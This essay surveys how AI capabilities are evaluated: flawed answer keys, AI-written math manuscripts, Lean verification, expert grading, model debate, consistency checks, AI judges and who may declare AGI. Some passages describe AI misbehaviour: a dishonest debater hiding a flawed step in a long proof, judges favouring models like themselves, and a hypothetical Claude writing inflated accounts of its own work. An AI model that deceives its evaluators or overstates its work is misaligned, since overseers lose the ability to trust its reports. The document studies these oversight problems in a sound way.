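Suppose 20% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 80%. A weaker model that gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right, and repeats the key-writer's mistake on half of the rest, scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 86%.

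The order of the models hardly changed after Epoch corrected FrontierMath, but their scores rose a lot. GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and Digital Applied attributes this mostly to errors in the old answer keys that caused right answers to be marked wrong. This explanation barely fits the numbers. A score of 35% is 17 of the tier's 48 private problems. Epoch repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so if GPT-5.5 gained credit for all 12 and kept its original 17, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. Either it solved nearly every repaired problem, or some of the rise came from luck or different test settings.

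### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam with one of its agents and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to fully check its accuracy.

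The organisers kept only questions that leading models got "wrong", which probably made this worse, because a correct answer is always marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. If the models fail all 50 and also fail 20% of the 950 sound ones, the exam keeps 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong keys. Filtering with stronger models produces a harder exam with a larger share of wrong keys. If the models fail only 5% of the sound questions, about half of the questions kept have wrong keys.

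*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) is the largest audit so far and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each problem, answer and worked solution separately. Frontier models also attempted each question eight times, to show where they and the key disagreed. In-house experts then approved 668 questions unchanged. Where a question looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of the 1,143 questions had wrong answers.

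One bad question asked for the expected acceptance rate when one model drafts text and an identical model accepts or rejects each word. The answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that hardware introduces tiny numerical differences into the calculation, but the correct theoretical answer is exactly 1.

These are some of the scores on the text-only questions, before and after the audit. The last two columns cover only questions with a revised problem or answer:

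| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The bad questions had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Presumably, many of the answers it had given with high confidence were correct but had been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

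Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much as its rivals. A more serious concern is that models also suggested some of the repairs. The experts made the final decisions, but if they favoured answers on which the models agreed, the procedure would have raised the models' scores. Specialists who had never seen the models' answers could test for this by checking a sample of the repairs.

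The same worry applies to a method that takes less work. The statistics study *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key, then checked each one by hand. It found two errors in the key to a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The method works well when a person can easily settle the disagreement. It can't find a mistake that the models share with the key, and it becomes circular if the person simply trusts the models.

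### 722 manuscripts

An open problem has no answer key. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis.

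Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that the results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

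OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

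The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this does not estimate the error rate, because few people can have read more than a handful of the manuscripts by then. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that have not been verified in Lean.

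Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it if a journal had sent it to him. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. This is weak evidence against the result, because Sol is a less capable model and may also have failed to follow the proof.

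OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings. So far, published reports describe more corrections than independent confirmations. This would be expected after a few weeks even if nearly all the proofs were right, because reviewing a major result can take months or years.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. People can therefore rely on a proof that none of them could have found or followed.

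People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what they meant. The twin prime conjecture holds that, for every number *N*, there are two different primes larger than *N* that are at most 2 apart. Suppose someone types this into Lean but forgets to require that the primes be different. Any prime is 0 apart from itself, so the statement now follows from the ancient proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but the proof wouldn't establish anything about twin primes. To spot the omission, a person has to understand the conjecture and be able to read Lean, but doesn't have to be able to prove the conjecture.

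An author can also add an unproved assumption or leave a gap in a proof and mark it as unfinished. Lean can list everything a theorem relies on, so a careful reader can catch either without following the mathematics. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) takes roughly this approach to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release in which every result had a Lean proof. The article claims no standing to judge the results and discusses only how they are guaranteed.

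Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that experts who read those ten results found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, explained that GPT-5 had only found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Correct Lean proofs of all ten solutions would not have exposed the mistake.

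One remedy is to settle the meaning of a problem before any model attempts it. Bloom has since selected 68 open Erdős problems for a benchmark listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The problems are already written in Lean, so people need to check each statement only once, and a computer can then grade every attempt. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another Epoch benchmark, which includes an open problem only if a computer can verify its solution. These rules make grading reliable, but they exclude work such as proposing a useful new definition, which has no formal statement to prove.

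### Experts marking proofs and papers

When there is no formal proof, experts have to read the argument. In the First Proof challenge, mathematicians set research problems that they have already solved. OpenAI tried the first ten in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

In June, graders met at Harvard for two days to mark AI systems' answers to a later set. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, and several answers fell close to that line. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that a few proofs were correct and very different from the human authors' own, while others were correct but strange or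 clunky. So the experts could evaluate methods they hadn't thought of, at least for problems they knew extremely well.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the same advantage to test an agent on AI research, which rarely has anything like a proof. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when the data given to a model for tables differs from what is expected. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers for each question. Researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

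The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken software and ran hundreds of experiments with little human help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal could work. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

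Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, although the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, and a reader outside the field can follow Nguyen's main objection. The usual alternative, blind peer review, is also unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

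The study shows that experts can recognise bad AI research on a question they have spent months on. It doesn't show that they would recognise research better than their own, because they never saw any. A grader who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers that the agents consulted, but it also applies to the human graders, who raised many of the same objections. This kind of grading is also slow, which is one reason the study covered only two papers.

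### Two models argue in front of a judge

Most judges know much less about a question than these authors did. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of such a judge. This helps the judge because each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges two-choice questions about long stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two models that had read the story debated over several rounds, each defending one answer, and software checked whether their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive,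 which suggests that the right answer was easier to defend than the wrong one.

The verified quotations probably mattered a lot. If one debater claims that the captain lied and the other quotes him telling the truth, the judge has real evidence to weigh. In an earlier experiment, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short written arguments for opposing answers to hard reading questions, along with passages from the text, and found no improvement. Humans wrote those arguments, and there was only one round, so the debaters couldn't reply to each other.

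Debate helps less when the judge has all the information but can't reason well enough to use it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges consistently did better with debate than with a single adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong. But debate clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. The results were mixed on mathematics, programming and logic. Those tasks are closer to judging a proof by a more capable model, where the judge can read every line and still not know whether the proof is right.

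*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used human judges with strong prior opinions about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with a single adviser. Judges with mainstream views gained the most, but sceptical judges also moved towards the accurate answer. Researchers can measure accuracy only when the answers are known, so all of these experiments test debate on questions that somebody can already settle. It isn't clear how far the results extend to questions that nobody can settle.

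Long arguments are a particular problem for debate. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a thousand-step proof, knowing that one step is wrong but not which. If the honest debater finds the bad step, the judge has to check only that step. But the honest debater may not be able to find it either, and can then only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which anyone could also say about a sound proof. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who ran early debate experiments with people, called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

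### Catching contradictions

An evaluator can sometimes show that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. If someone says that a box weighs more than a chair, the chair more than a table, and the table more than the box, an evaluator can tell without weighing anything that at least one of those claims is false.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri et al., 2023) applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess program far stronger than any human gave very different evaluations to positions that were equivalent by symmetry. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse and then better again over time, although a record can only improve. A model making bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his record. People could recognize these errors without knowing the best chess move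 or the correct bail decision.

Betting can measure how badly a model's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a team a 60% chance of winning a match and a 60% chance of not winning it. A bettor can sell the model two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the team wins and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. She collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so she makes 20 cents either way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) used this kind of guaranteed profit to score models' forecasts, and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate once the results were known.

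But a consistent model can still be wrong, and training a model to pass consistency checks might produce one that makes the same mistake every time. The evaluator also has to know which answers should agree. This is easy for a chess position and its mirror image, but much harder for two legal cases, where a small difference in the facts might justify different decisions.

A contradiction also doesn't show which of the conflicting answers is wrong. When a model disagreed with a FrontierMath answer key, for example, Epoch knew that at least one of them was wrong, but a mathematician still had to work out which.

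## Can AI systems serve as the judges?

Expert marking is too slow for most evaluations. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir et al., 2026), 47 business specialists graded six models' answers to 413 management problems. Each problem took a grader about five hours, and the study used more than 4,000 hours in all. An AI judge, a language model that grades other models' output, is far cheaper. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) estimates that 19,500 comparisons between answers would cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model and about $82,000 with people.

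### From a prompt to a verdict

The judge's prompt usually contains the question, the answer and a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns a high or low score. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the definition is

*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*)

where *x* is the thing under evaluation, *C* is everything else in the prompt, *J* is the judging model and *ŷ* is its verdict. Some newer judges also carry out explicit checks, such as searching the web, before they decide.

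Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They gave models research problems that scientists had recently solved and asked for a method that might work. The judge first searched the web to check whether a proposal relied on anything published after a cutoff date. It then gave the proposal separate scores from 0 to 10 for how well it addressed the problem, how specific it was, how new it was and how feasible it was. The overall score was the average of these four.

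A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that this method scales poorly, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this problem but can miss small differences.

Calibration means comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones and correcting for the difference. Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. Experts then mark a random 200 of them. The judge accepted 82% of those 200, while the experts accepted 74%. The judge's acceptance rate is about 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 72%. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations skip this step and either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply a rough fix, such as asking the judge several times.

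Correcting an AI judge for a known bias is risky without human labels. AI judges tend to favour long answers, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that subtracting the effect of length made a judge worse at picking out the best summaries in one collection, because the people who had rated the summaries also gave higher scores to longer ones. A longer summary may contain more of what the reader needs.

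### Half the labels at best

AI judges can speed up marking, but experts still have to label some answers to calibrate them, which limits the time saved. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, even the best correction can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. For example, an evaluator who would need 1,000 labels to measure the model's accuracy precisely enough without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge marks a million more answers.

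The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the experts mark a random sample, and that the corrected estimate is right on average. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model being judged answers correctly. This naturally describes an older judge evaluating a new frontier model, provided that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

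An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge marks 100 of the answers incorrectly. The most useful judge with that many mistakes catches all 100 wrong answers, so its mistakes are all rejections of right answers. It therefore rejects 200 answers, and a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging, at most half of its rejections are correct. Suppose the model makes 100 errors and the judge overlooks 30 of them. The judge correctly rejects the other 70, but because it makes at least 100 mistakes in total, it must also reject at least 70 correct answers.

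The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which measures how uncertain each answer's mark is. For a mark that is right with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Without the judge, that is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, no uncertainty remains about the 800 accepted answers, and the 200 rejected ones each have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, so the average is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The evaluator therefore needs

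0.05 / 0.09 ≈ 56%

as many labels, or about 560 instead of 1,000. If the model's error rate is *e*, the same calculation gives a share of 1 / (2(1 − *e*)). This gets closer to one half as the model improves but never goes below it. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other pattern of mistakes, and no cleverer unbiased correction, can beat one half.

In practice, the saving is usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The saving was larger when the judge could express uncertainty, but it stayed below half when the model being judged was as good as the judge.

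An AI judge may be able to replace more than half of the expert labels when judging is easier than answering, as it is with factoring. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number of expert labels needed from 1,000 to 125. The theorem also applies to human judges, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they are marking, their votes can't replace more than half of the expert labels.

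Without any correction, a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and 20 wrong, and marks a model's answer right if it matches its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 of the other 20, so its true score is 85. Model B gets the 80 right and 15 of the others, so its true score is 95. The judge gives A a 95, because they agree on the 80 and on the 15 questions that both get wrong. It gives B an 85, because they share only 5 wrong answers.

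An AI judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, because frontier models often differ by only a few points, agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order without further assumptions.

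### How well do AI judges agree with people?

Wu and colleagues compared their AI judge's scores for research proposals with those of human experts and described the agreement as moderate. They also used an AI to check whether the questions were sound, and it did better at this. In a study covering 200 scientific events, human reviewers found 86% to 97% of the questions it had kept acceptable, depending on the format. Checking whether a question matches its source is a much better-defined task than judging the quality of a research idea.

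Arnal and colleagues made a more detailed comparison. Two specialists independently graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored five general qualities from 1 to 5, checked the answer against a list of requirements written by the question's author, and ranked all six answers. DeepSeek v4-Pro then did the same grading. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

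| Basis of the ranking | Two specialists | AI judge and one specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Scores for general qualities | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| List of requirements | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The AI judge therefore agreed with a typical specialist more closely than two specialists agreed with each other. It also ranked the six models in the same overall order as the specialists but exaggerated the differences between them. On general qualities, the specialists' average scores ran from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Claude Fable 5. The AI's ran from 2.72 to 4.54, a spread about two-thirds wider. On the list of requirements, the specialists put Fable 5 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, while the AI put it 9.9 points ahead.

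Arnal and colleagues consider the high correlation an artefact of these stretched scores. Stretching can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every gap by the same amount leaves the order unchanged, and Kendall's τ depends only on the order. Noise in the human grades could also produce the pattern. Suppose each specialist's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.6 with the answers' real quality, and the specialists' errors are unrelated. Two specialists' scores will then correlate at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but a perfectly accurate judge's scores would correlate at 0.6 with each specialist's.

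The AI judge may therefore have been more accurate than a single specialist. But it would also get a high correlation if it responded consistently to something specialists like that has little to do with quality, such as a confident tone. The study can't separate these explanations, and it tested only one AI judge. Under either explanation, anyone who relied on the AI judge's stretched scores would overestimate the best model's lead.

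Feng and colleagues avoided the need for correct answers by testing whether judges contradict themselves. They took 650 questions with six answers each and showed the judge every pair of answers twice, in both orders. A judge that prefers an answer when it comes first should still prefer it when it comes second. In the easy version, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all came from one model and were much closer in quality. These are the shares of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order:

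| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| 20 graduate students (50 questions) | 15% | 33% |

The human figures look poor, but they measure something slightly different from the AI figures. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different students so that nobody would remember an earlier choice. A changed verdict could mean that the order influenced someone or that two students had different tastes. By contrast, each AI figure compares one model's verdicts on both orders. The students would probably have scored higher if each had judged both orders with a long enough break in between, so the table doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent than a typical student.

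It does show that people's verdicts are an unreliable standard in close cases. If a second qualified person would often have chosen differently, an AI judge that disagrees with the first person hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Some of the AI judges' inconsistency was easy to reduce. When a judge wrote its own rubric for a question and used it for every pair, verdicts changed about 16% less often. Combining several models into a panel usually helped a little. Having copies of one model debate before deciding mostly made the verdicts less consistent, though this differs from a debate in front of a human judge.

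### A judge that makes the same mistakes

Language models tend to rate their own answers too highly, so some leaderboards don't rank the model that acts as judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that this isn't enough, because judges also favour other models that resemble them.

They began by measuring how similar two models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. An older measure, error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond that:

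*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the observed agreement and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, *k* is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to stop counting two different wrong answers as agreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Nine models, working without an answer key, judged the written answers of 39 models to thousands of hard questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

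Models similar to the judge might get higher scores simply because capable judges resemble capable models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge that marks answers from its own knowledge will accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

The judges were all open models from 2024, and judges with an answer key should be much less vulnerable. The same problem could still affect newer evaluations. GPT-5.4-mini gave research proposals by GPT-5.4, also from the same company, an average score of 5.04, compared with 4.02 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 also scored higher, by 79% to 70%, on multiple-choice questions about the same research, which needed no judge. Its lead is probably real, but favouritism may explain some of the gap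 in the proposal scores. A second judge from another company would help to check this.

Using models from several companies as judges may become less effective over time. Goel and colleagues report that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. A panel of judges with the same blind spots is little better than any one of them, as Mahran's partition theory also predicts.

### Teaching a judge what experts look for

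Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, propose building AI judges around the reasoning of carefully chosen experts. They first interview senior practitioners about why real AI answers are good or bad. A small team turns the interviews into written standards, and a separate group of experts uses those standards to label a set of answers. Engineers then adjust an AI judge until its labels match the experts' labels, without changing the standards to suit the judge.

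They tried this on AI answers about news and politics. One judge classified the sources an answer cited as, for example, scholarly, journalistic or commercial. Another decided whether an answer was politically neutral. The neutrality rules depend on the request, so a model that argues for a tax cut because the user asked it to isn't biased, but one that accepts a false premise in a question may be.

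The table reports agreement between experts as Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It reports the judge's performance as F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when the judge misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Task | Agreement between two experts (α) | AI judge against the experts' verdict (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
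| State-controlled source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Politically neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Left, right or other lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so the judge's 0.86 doesn't mean that it was more reliable than the experts. The experts' own score on the direction of political lean fell just short of the 0.67 minimum set by Goldfarb and colleagues.

The judge with expert standards was much better at finding bad sources than AI agents that wrote their own rubrics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.30 for OpenAI's Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. But the experts' category of "bad" sources included all commercial content, and the other agents never saw the categories, so they may have scored lower because they didn't know the experts' definition, not because they lacked judgement. A fairer test would give them the written standards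 and see how much the rest of the process adds. Even the expert-guided judge agreed only weakly with experts on the sourcing of whole answers, with a correlation of 0.37.

All five authors work at Forum AI, which developed the method. They argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own work. For the same reason, an outside group should test Forum AI's judges before anyone relies on these results. The numbers look plausible, and the paper includes the unflattering ones.

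The method would be hard to extend to claims about human-level cognition, because that subject may not yet have any experts to interview. An AI judge trained to copy experts will also copy their blind spots. If a model's proof is beyond the experts who wrote the standards, the judge can't learn from their labels whether the proof is sound.

### Can an AI certify another AI's cognition?

Suppose a company asks its best model whether a new model reasons as well as a person, and the answer is yes. To trust that verdict, we would have to believe that the judging model can recognise good reasoning, think of other explanations for the new model's successes and tell when a question is beyond its ability. Those abilities are among those in dispute, so anyone who doubts that current models have them has little reason to accept the verdict.

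Anthropic has done something similar on a smaller scale. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. It noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

Those ratings are less circular than a verdict on cognition, because engineers can check the record of who led a project. If the same model made both sets of ratings, a constant bias probably couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. But the bias could have grown if newer versions of Claude write more impressive accounts of their work and a related model gives them too much credit for it. Anthropic could test this by having engineers rate a random sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings, then using the engineers' ratings to correct the total, as in the example of the 10,000 answers.

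Human labels provide an independent check on AI judges only if people made them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 sets of computer code that already had quality scores. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those 15 had scored the other 39. Most of the "agreement with the truth" in that test was therefore agreement between two models, which the paper acknowledges but the final percentage alone does not show.

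Defenders of AI judges can reply that human judges have no independent certifier either. Professors examine the students who later become professors, and nobody more capable than humans checks the results. The specialists in *EuroExec* often ranked the same answers differently, and many answer keys written by experts have turned out to be wrong. Requiring a certifier for every judge would also lead to the endless regress that Mahran describes.

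This is a good reply to the claim that only people can judge, but it doesn't make AI judges as trustworthy as human ones. Both can earn trust without a certifier, but people have had much longer to do so. We trust structural engineers partly because their bridges stay up. An AI judge could build a similar record by correctly predicting which new tasks a model will fail, and its predictions would have some value even if nobody could explain how it made them.

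Human judges also have the advantage that their mistakes are less like a model's. Suppose a human expert misses 20% of a model's errors, and a second judge's misses are unrelated to the expert's. If the second judge also misses 20%, only 4% of the errors get past both. If the second judge is an AI that shares the model's misconceptions and misses 80%, 16% get past both. Human judges aren't fully independent of the model either, since it was trained on human writing and will have picked up some popular mistakes that they also believe.

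## Who has claimed the authority to declare human-level AI?

No judge, human or AI, is generally trusted to decide whether AI has reached human level, but several people and organisations have announced verdicts. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to specify in a contract who would decide, because large payments between them depended on the answer.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". The two companies put almost the same definition of AGI into their contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

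The definition is hard to apply. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $30,000 a year and 40 engineers who earn $90,000, and an AI outperforms all the clerks but none of the engineers. The AI can do most of the work if we count workers, but only a third if we count wages. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks why economic value should define general intelligence at all, since it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

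Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's future products if OpenAI declared AGI, and reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Each man's opinion suited his company's interests, though both may have been sincere.

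The companies also seem to have tried a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed agreement from the previous year. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profit is a poor measure of cognition, although this test seems to avoid the problem of judging a mind because accountants can measure profits. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody concluded that its search engine was as intelligent as a person. A human-level system might also earn very little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. And because the test was about the *ability* to generate profits, someone might still have had to predict future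 earnings.

### The panel that nobody named

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it hadn't finished restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, so Microsoft was in a strong position to ask for changes. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, if OpenAI declared AGI, an "independent expert panel" would verify the declaration.

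OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

Under the announced terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It could therefore reject a premature claim, but it couldn't act if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it.

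Neither company appears to have said who would sit on the panel, who would choose the members or what test they would use. It is also unclear whether the $100 billion test still applied, how sure the members had to be, or whether they would publish their reasons. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked in November 2025 how the experts would decide. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the October terms still stood, and OpenAI added that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but neither explained how the experts would decide.

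The verdict could have depended on who sat on the panel and which standard they applied. Economists would be well qualified to apply the charter's definition, since it concerns paid work, but an odd choice to apply the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives ten points to memory storage. Without these details, nobody outside the two companies could judge whether the panel was competent.

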